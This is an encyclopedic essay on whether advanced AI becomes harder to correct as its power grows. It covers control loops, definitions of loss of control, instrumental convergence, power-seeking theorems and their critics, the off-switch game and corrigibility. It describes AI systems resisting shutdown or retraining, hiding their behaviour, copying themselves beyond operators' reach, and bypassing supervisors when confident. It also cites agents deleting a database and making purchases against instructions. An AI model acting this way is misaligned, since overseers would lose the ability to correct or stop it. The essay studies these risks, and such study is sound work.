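# Would advanced AI become harder to correct as its power grows? The loss-of-control argument and its critics

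## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Proponents of the loss-of-control argument, many of them AI safety researchers, hold that people lose the practical means to correct AI systems as those systems gain resources, ability and a place in essential services. A fault that is easy to fix this year would be harder to fix next year and eventually impossible to fix. Some critics doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

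In a hypothetical example of the argument, a delivery firm buys an AI scheduler to plan its drivers' shifts and routes. In the first month, a dispatcher notices that some drivers are getting too little rest. The firm switches the scheduler off on Friday, and the dispatchers go back to their spreadsheets on Monday. In the fifth year, the same fault appears. By then the dispatchers have left, the fleet has tripled, customers have contracts for delivery times that nobody could plan by hand, and payroll and fuel purchasing both depend on the scheduler's output. Months pass before a manager finds the fault, and switching the scheduler off would stop deliveries for weeks and probably put the firm out of business.

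The off switch works as well as before. But the *stopping cost*, meaning everything the firm would lose by shutting down or replacing the system, has grown from almost nothing to enough to ruin the firm. The firm is now in a state of *dependence*, meaning that withdrawing the system would interrupt something people need and cannot quickly replace. This could happen even if the scheduler were no cleverer than the dispatchers were and resisted nobody.

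### Correction and its three steps

Correction means noticing that an AI system is doing something unwanted, deciding to change or stop it, and making that decision take effect. These steps follow the control loop, an old idea from engineering. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated for as long as the goal remains, and they collect cases in which one step fails while the others work.

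A bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app may cut routes that elderly passengers need, because few of them use the app. The managers decide sensibly and act promptly, but the data misleads them. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, engineers had identified the danger that rubber seals would fail in the cold, but NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to a schedule, launched the space shuttle anyway. A doctor may recognise an infection and choose the right antibiotic, but the drug may arrive after the infection has spread.

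In the delivery firm's fifth year, the noticing step fails first, because nobody draws up a rival schedule any more. The stopping cost then affects the deciding step, because it gives the managers good reason not to press the button, even though they still could. An AI system that worked against correction would be more likely to interfere with noticing, by hiding what it does, or with carrying out the correction, by copying itself to computers that its operators cannot reach.

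A control loop can have all its parts working and still be too weak. Chin and colleagues draw on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued in his "law of requisite variety" (1956) that a controller needs enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the thing it controls. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can sense, decide and heat, but it can't keep a room warm. An air defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Much of the worry about AI concerns this sort of failure, in which human checks stay the same while the AI systems they oversee become faster and more numerous.

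Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not have come about anyway. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and concerns goals at a particular level. A delivery firm's drivers steer the trucks, for example, but the firm still controls whether the parcels arrive. Handing a task to a machine is therefore not in itself a loss of control. Nobody has complete control, but the argument about AI requires only that people might later be able to correct less than they can now. Some writers have concluded that people cannot lose control because they never had it completely, but that seems too quick.

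### What counts as losing control

The definition most widely used by governments is probably the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. In the report's terms, people have lost control if nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults its user falls far short of this definition. So does the scheduler, because its failure would ruin one firm while other firms' deliveries continued. The scheduler illustrates a mechanism that would have to operate on a far larger scale to count as loss of control.

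Other definitions are easier to meet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, observe that on a literal reading this has already happened, because a coding system wiped a company's whole production database after its user had told it to change nothing. They doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases. Still, two people may agree on every fact and disagree about whether loss of control is already here or speculative, only because they define it differently.

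The *Report*'s definition covers both cases where recovering control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the two because an emergency plan is useful only if recovery is possible; otherwise, people can plan only for prevention. Gruetzemacher adds that engineers can move cases from one category to the other. For instance, fitting power stations with shutdown controls that only a person can operate by hand might make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though still very costly. This gives sceptics some support, since it means that people may gain means of correcting AI over time as well as lose them.

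People could lose control in two ways. In *active* loss of control, AI systems resist or evade correction. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate so much that they can no longer oversee the systems or reverse what they have done. Bengio and colleagues focus mainly on active loss and name three conditions for it. The systems must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them with enough access to do harm. The propensity is most likely in a *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. Passive loss requires no such propensity. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes "adversarial" from "accidental" loss, though the accidental class also includes sudden events, such as many AI systems competing for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene.

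Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without machines gaining it. If litigants swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court can no longer reliably find out what happened, even though no AI system has taken charge of it. The loss-of-control argument therefore can't be dismissed simply by replying that machines have no desire to rule. But this notion of loss is very broad. It includes a broken thermostat, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses in their sense have been around for a long time. To meet the *Report*'s definition, one must also show that the loss would be widespread and that undoing it would be impossible or prohibitively difficult.

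Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain. Examples are the deleted database and the shopping agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest offer. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can end it, though doing so may require great sacrifice. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and technicians pull the machines offline while the system resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be.

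The scheme came out of a review of 130 works, in which Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation, because the estimated damage in all 12 exceeded a threshold of about $1.4 billion, which the reviewers had adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. These counts describe the scenarios people have written about and don't measure how likely they are.

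The method is also poorly suited to an argument about time because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both of its measures, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their chart therefore doesn't separate a short disaster from a smaller harm that nobody can end. The scheduler in its fifth year would count only as a deviation if judged by cost, even though deviations are supposed to be easy to stop. They also excluded human disempowerment from the review as too uncertain, and that category would include many of the passive cases.

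### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry began in June 1863 with a half-joking letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding, and predicts that people will end up as well-kept domestic animals. Butler writes that people become more subservient to machines "day by day", as more people spend their lives tending and improving the machines. The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. Butler adds that if anyone says this is impossible, this proves that "the mischief is already done".

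That last step is a simple form of the passive version, in which people are still in control only if they could stop using the machines. It is a poor proof, because a town cannot do without its water pumps, yet the pumps do not govern the town. Butler himself thought that machines would also depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and he expected the machines to treat people kindly for that reason.

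Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) takes the argument further in the chapters called *The Book of the Machines*. The people of an imaginary country have read a treatise on the danger and have destroyed all machinery less than 271 years old. The novel also considers the harm of acting early. The treatise admits that giving up machines will cause much suffering now, but holds that people will otherwise be slowly overtaken by their own creations. As Gruetzemacher notes, the machines in the novel never take control.

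Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, said that at some stage we should expect machines "to take control". He cited *Erewhon* but gave a different reason. Butler's people had sunk into tending their machines, whereas Turing thought machines would outclass people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views on intelligent machines, interprets the remark as aimed at intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

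The mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced speed into the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time, but warned that the machine may finish its task first, when criticism comes too late to matter. He also warned about badly chosen goals. A machine that learns to win a war game whose rules do not match what the country wants may achieve "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival. Either problem alone might be manageable, but together they mean that nobody discovers the error in the goal until the machine has acted on it.

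Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive domain. Bostrom argued that such a system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for it to dominate the world, and that a misaligned system would have reason to behave well until then. If so, years of good conduct would be weak evidence of safety, and people might lose the chance to correct the system without any sign that it needed correcting.

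### The argument in five premises

*Power*, in what follows, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, computing capacity, information, position or force. Put together from these sources and their successors, the argument runs:

1. AI systems come to command more and more of the resources that give power.
2. Their ability outgrows people's ability to check what they do.
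3. Essential functions come to depend on them.
4. These changes reinforce one another faster than the means of correction improve.
5. Past some point, correction is impossible or costs more than people can afford.

So correction is easiest early.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which compares how fast AI systems grow more powerful with how fast the means of correcting them improve. A critic can accept that AI systems are becoming more capable and that firms rely on them more each year, but still reject the conclusion by holding that monitoring, law and engineering improve at least as fast. If they do, a more powerful system may be no harder to correct than a weaker one was.

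The fifth premise adds a deadline, the *point of no return*, after which no available human action would restore control. Without this premise, one could still conclude that delay makes correction harder, as delay makes many things harder. The point of no return might exist even if no one could date it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which the moment of loss is hard to identify, especially beforehand.

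The easiest time to correct a system is not necessarily the best time. The managers of the delivery firm could have dropped the scheduler most easily in the first month, when they knew least about whether it was any good. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The argument gives a reason to act early, which has to be weighed against the value of learning more.

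The two versions of the argument use the premises differently. In the version where AI systems *seek* power, correction eventually becomes impossible, mainly because the systems' resources grow (1) and the gap in ability widens (2). Dependence (3) helps but is not strictly necessary, since a system nobody relied on could still conceal its behaviour and copy itself out of reach. This version also needs a premise not on the list, that some highly capable systems will be misaligned and will act accordingly. Its defenders usually appeal to *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as resources and continued operation, serve almost any final goal.

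Where people *hand over* power, dependence (3) is essential, and correction more often ends because people can no longer do without the systems. It is enough that people assign resources to the systems (1) and lose the ability to check them (2), which can happen without any change in the systems if human skills decay. No system has to resist correction. Writers on *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human participation, extend this version from single firms to whole societies. The two versions can also combine, since managers who depend on a system too much to switch it off will be slow to investigate signs that it is misaligned.

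Finally, both versions assume that something will need correcting. The town depends on its water pumps, but few would call that a catastrophe while the pumps keep doing what people want. In the power-seeking version the problem is misalignment, while in the other it might be a change in what people want or an ordinary defect like the missing rest breaks. Stix and colleagues argue that even a complete solution to misalignment would leave ordinary malfunctions, because they are so hard to rule out in advance. A society too dependent on its systems to switch them off would have to live with each malfunction until somebody found a way to fix it with the system still running.

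## Would AI systems gather resources, and would people lose by it?

The argument's first premise is that AI systems will gain control of more and more of the resources that give power. A system might acquire money, computing capacity or access for itself because these help it reach its goals. People might also give it these things because it does more useful work with them. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued mostly about systems that acquire power for themselves.

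### Why almost any goal might call for power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal, in most circumstances it might face. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it is switched off, so either goal would give it a reason to stay in operation. A machine built to make paperclips would also have a reason to stop its engineers from giving it a different goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

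Some of the examples sound absurd. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. Bostrom argues that high intelligence would not necessarily prevent this. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The machine might understand that people would object and go ahead anyway, because its goal gives their objections no weight.

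Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most items on such lists are forms of power or ways of getting it. Goal preservation bears most directly on correction, because correcting a system often means changing its goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, a system might resist being switched off and still have no reason to resist retraining.

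Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built the idea into an argument with six premises. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power (such as research, strategy and persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
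3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will do great damage (say, more than $1 trillion in total).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity.
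6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The third, fourth and fifth premises rely on instrumental convergence, which is supposed to explain why flawed objectives would lead to power-seeking rather than only to bad work. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their individual probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the estimate highly unstable.

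### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show mathematically that a tendency to seek power can arise without anything resembling human ambition. Sceptics have long suspected that talk of power-hungry machines merely projects such ambition onto them. The paper models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time.

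Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down, an end state it can never leave. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go to any one of three other end states and stay there. We don't know the agent's reward function, so we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent is patient enough that only its final destination matters, the optimal action is the one that leads to the end state with the highest reward. That action is shutdown one time in four and going to the junction three times in four.

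Going to the junction is optimal more often than shutting down only because three of the four end states lie beyond it, and nothing in the example gives the agent a wish to survive. If nine end states lay beyond the junction, going there would be optimal nine times in ten. The result also depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare the reward for standing at the junction with the reward for being shut down. If those rewards came from the same distribution, it would choose each half the time.

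Turner and colleagues also define "most reward functions" without drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 4 falls on shutdown in six of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. So for any four different rewards, three quarters of the assignments favour the junction. The general theorems extend this to any environment in which the options on one side contain a relabelled copy of the options on the other.

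They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at the state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can earn starting from s if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this equals the probability above.)

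None of this settles how a trained system will behave. The theorems concern agents that act optimally in a known environment, and extending them to trained systems was left to future work. "Most reward functions" also refers to a count of mathematical possibilities, and developers don't choose among those at random. A company that trains a customer service agent is trying to get one of the rare reward functions it would want.

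Later work narrows the gap somewhat. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two further results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency to seek power holds for a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected towards different goals, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent whose learned goal is consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner and Tadepalli's result describes tendencies across a space of goals, which need not hold for any particular system. Turner has also argued that trained systems do not, in general, pursue the reward used to train them. If so, knowing which rewards favour keeping options open does little to predict what a trained system will pursue.

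### The objections of Thorstad and Gallow

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to the theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also challenges the informal argument. It separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim, the strongest, implies catastrophe. Thorstad gives a personal example of the gap between the claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

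The usual reply is that an AI system might lack such scruples, because training is an unreliable way to instil goals. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but points out that they come from very simple systems, and that a slightly wrong goal is very different from indifference to humanity's fate. Modern language models understand much of what people value. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

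That answer is weak evidence, because a model may answer a hypothetical question correctly and act differently when it has tools and a target to meet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, so understanding a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it. Still, breaking the rules of a test is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the strongest claim needs its own argument.

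Thorstad objects that the theorems show at most that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which a system could do without wanting to take over anything. This seems to damage an argument for human extinction more than one about correction, since a system that avoids shutdown is already harder to correct. But it does count against the first premise. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. By their definition of power, an agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales is also seeking power.

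Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way one counts end states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. In the example above, ten separate sheep-counting states would make Dreamland optimal ten times in thirteen. If the counting argument is sound, we can make powerful agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If instead no sensible agent would care which sheep it counts, then the number of states does not predict behaviour unless we know which differences the agent cares about. A defender could plausibly say that the real world contains far more differences worth caring about than any Dreamland, but that is an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such assumptions.

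Finally, Thorstad denies that rearranging an agent's values shows what it could easily have valued. Someone who helps an old lady across the road need not have been lucky to turn out decent, even though reversing their values on paper would give someone who robs her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Upbringing and moral learning don't produce values at random, and neither does AI training. How reassuring this is depends on how well training works, which is an empirical question.

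Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants what Thorstad disputes. Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what it would then be likely to do. Something may be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but most people sensibly don't try to become billionaires, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail. Gallow argues that we can't just assume a superintelligence would have little trouble getting such things, because what counts as trouble depends on what the agent doesn't want, and we were treating its desires as unknown.

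Gallow then proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options, or several choices in a row, an agent with random desires is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

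The bias against chance arises because a random agent's likes and dislikes mostly cancel out in a gamble over a thousand outcomes. Such a gamble is rarely the agent's best or worst option, whereas the agent may love or hate a single definite outcome. At the junction, this bias can work against the bias towards having more choices later. The junction offers more choices, but a long and active future may also be much less predictable than being switched off. Gallow says it is hard to tell which bias will be stronger in a given case.

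On Gallow's assumptions, the chance that going to the junction is the better choice in the example above lies between one half and three quarters. The four complete plans are to shut down, or to go to the junction and then choose A, B or C. If all four have definite results, the chance is three quarters. It falls towards one half as the results of A, B and C become more uncertain. It can't fall below one half, because shutdown has only an even chance of being better than any one of the other plans, and it has to be better than all three. So there is still a bias towards keeping options open in this simple case, but it may be slight, and it would be a poor basis for predicting catastrophe.

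### When near-absolute power comes within reach

Tarsney tries to save what is true in the original idea. On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

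Most real choices aren't like this, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first position, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it five chances in six. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes should take the second, which gives it one chance in two instead of one in three. The better position therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

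The problem of ranking mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will), because that position includes nearly everything any other position offers. Most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI systems will behave.

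This gives some support to the claim that correction gets harder with time. A weak system has little to gain from trying to seize power, because it would probably fail. If later systems have a real chance of success, the same goals may give them a much stronger reason to try. But the stronger incentive depends on the prospect of near-absolute power, which greater ability doesn't always bring. If many AI systems and human institutions advance together and keep each other in check, each could become far more capable without any of them coming close to such power. Tarsney also leaves open whether the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

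### Power that people hand over

AI systems can gain power without seeking it, because people give it to them. A firm that uses an AI agent to buy supplies has to give it a budget, an account with each supplier and authority to sign contracts up to some limit. If the agent does well, the firm raises the limit. The delivery firm's scheduler came to steer payroll and fuel purchasing in much the same way. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, lists this voluntary handover among the claims that would make an AI takeover more plausible, since systems that already run parts of the economy and the armed forces would be well placed to seize more power.

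Governments may have even stronger reasons to do it. Rendall and colleagues expect states that want more international influence to build the most powerful AI systems, and to want systems that serve their interests. States that hold back would probably lose influence to those that don't. AI systems would then accumulate power because their owners told them to, and Rendall and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

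Thorstad's and Gallow's objections don't apply to this route, because it doesn't depend on what the system's goals are, so it seems the safer support for the first premise. It is also less alarming on its own, because whoever grants a budget can usually cut it, and a bank can close an account. Granted power makes correction harder only if people become unable or unwilling to take it back, or if a system uses it to gain more.

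### When AI systems gain, do people lose?

If AI systems do become powerful, by either route, people won't necessarily have less power. Bales shows that to assume they will is to confuse two kinds of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when it is illegitimate, one party's gain is the other's loss. *Power to* do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways, and both parties can gain it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients it cures. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power to do things, so it doesn't directly imply that people lose anything.

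The argument needs a further step, and Bales considers three kinds of loss that this step might lead to. People suffer *domination* if AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* if they can no longer build decent lives, and *disenfranchisement* if humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without another. For example, AI systems might leave people most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy for their own civilisation. People could then live well but have no say in most of what happened.

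An AI system might cause any of these losses by controlling people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But it would have reason to do this only within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system below the zone couldn't control people, and one above it might not need their labour or be threatened by their interference. Every system might pass through the zone as its abilities grow, or the zone might not exist. Even within it, force may not be the best option. Nations often get what they want from one another more easily by trade than by war, and a system that used force would risk retaliation by people with AI systems of their own. In some economic models, a stronger AI system spares people out of self-interest.

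People could also lose out to a system that doesn't seek to control anybody. It might take land, energy or materials that they need, whether or not they were ever a threat to it. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, though nobody involved has anything against ants. How much people lose depends on how many resources the system's goal requires. Advising on a trade within the next minute takes few, but a system trying to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or scale, could always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. If they do and are also highly capable, the case that people would be radically disempowered is fairly strong, but Bales finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

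The stock of resources isn't always fixed. Suppose an AI system runs a mining company and invents a cheaper way to extract copper. The company earns more, and the price of copper falls, which leaves builders and their customers better off and able to do more too.

People may still have lost power over the system. If it spends part of its profits on running copies of itself in a dozen countries, its owners may no longer be able to shut it down. The system can gain the ability to keep running against their will only if they lose the ability to stop it. A society could therefore grow richer and healthier every year because of its AI systems while becoming less able to correct them.

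## How an ability gap weakens checking and switching off

The argument's second premise is that AI systems' abilities outgrow people's ability to check what the systems do. A system might be ahead of the people responsible for it in speed, quality of reasoning or number of copies. In the summary of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre writes that superintelligent systems could have all of these advantages, running hundreds of times faster than people, keeping far more in mind at once, and forming groups larger and more effective than any group of humans. But a system could have one advantage without the others, and each interferes with a different part of correction.

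### Speed, reasoning and number

Speed mostly affects the last step, making a decision take effect. Suppose a purchasing agent signs a contract every second and its manager needs ten minutes to read one. By the time the manager finds a bad clause in the first contract, the agent has signed about 600 more. The manager has noticed the fault and made the right decision, but too late for most of the contracts. A simple remedy is to make the agent wait for approval, but then the firm loses most of the agent's speed. That loss could be large. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that companies, and perhaps armies and governments, might operate a lot faster if AI systems ran them instead of people.

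On some tasks, better reasoning by an AI system makes it harder for people to notice that something is wrong. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, even if they could never have solved it. A forty-year investment plan for a pension fund is harder to check, because the trustees can't wait forty years to see if it works and may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it. They may also find it harder to decide what to do, since a system that reasons better than they do can probably argue better too. If they raise a doubt, they may get a reply they can't refute, whether or not it is sound.

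Running many copies of a system also makes faults harder to notice. Suppose copies of a medical chatbot hold 100,000 conversations a day and reviewers read a random 100 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in a hundred will appear in the sample on most days. A fault that affects one in 100,000 will harm somebody about once a day, but the reviewers will see it about once every three years. Copies can also make a system harder to correct, because someone has to find and stop all of them. But a company that knows where its copies are can repair them all with one update, which no employer can do with thousands of staff.

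### The off-switch game

A system might have reason to bypass its operators even if its only aim was to do what was best for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this would happen. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action and can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch.

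Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the person, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, deferring to the person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The AI does best by leaving the switch alone, since the person's choice is based on knowledge the AI lacks.

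Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability p. They sometimes stop a good action, and they sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 20 × p, or 6 − 14p. This is better than switching off as long as p is below about 0.43. The same sum for an AI that is more confident gives very different results:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching off | Deferring | Deferring is best if p is below |
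|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14p | 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5p | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 − 10.1p | 0.02 |

A more confident AI tolerates less human error. If the person is wrong one time in five, an AI that is 60% sure its action is right will defer, while one that is 95% sure will go ahead without asking. If the supervisor were too unreliable for either AI to defer to, the less confident one would switch itself off, and the more confident one would bypass the supervisor and act.

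Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. They described the AI's estimate of the action's value as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and found that the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, E is the average over the AI's estimate, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how strongly the person responds to the action's value. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the person pressed the switch at random. If the person did press it at random, the first term would be zero and the AI would gain nothing by waiting.

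The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can judge fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Most people would agree, which makes the result awkward. If an AI is correctly 95% sure that its action is good, and the person overseeing it errs one time in five, it serves that person better by ignoring them. The average payoff is 8.5, against 7.4 for deferring. But if the AI is overconfident and the true chance that its action is good is 60%, ignoring the person gives −2, while deferring would have given 3.2. The person can't easily tell which case they are in, and much of the point of an off switch is to let them find out.

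Correction could get harder as systems become more able, because they may have good reason to be more confident. If the tasks also become harder for people to judge, p rises. Both changes give the AI more reason to bypass the person. Designers could keep the AI uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI that is less certain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices. In their simulations, this effect was larger when the AI had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the requirement as a fine balance between keeping the AI uncertain and letting it choose well.

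The model includes only one decision, one person and one machine, with no deception or force, and disabling the switch carries no penalty. The person is also the AI's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The model's largest omission is probably misalignment. The AI in the game is trying to serve the person, so the result offers no reassurance about an AI that is trying to do something else.

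### Corrigibility

An AI system is *corrigible* if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to remove the incentive to resist that most goals seem to create. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues changed the agent's goal so that it would be indifferent to being switched off but otherwise behave as before. Roughly, if a paperclip machine expects to make a thousand paperclips, the designers count being switched off as worth a thousand paperclips too, so the machine gains nothing by blocking the switch.

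An AI that is indifferent to being switched off gains nothing by protecting the switch, so it has no reason to spare the switch's cable if the cable lies across the best place for a new paperclip press. An AI that is uncertain about its goal does have a reason to keep the switch working, but only while the uncertainty lasts. *The Veto Variable* considers what happens when it ends. If an agent regards its goal as settled and thinks it has nothing to learn from people's overrides, then other things equal, it benefits from a lower chance of being overridden, whatever its goal is. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing the people who hold the veto, but it wouldn't rule out harmlessly making sure they never used it.

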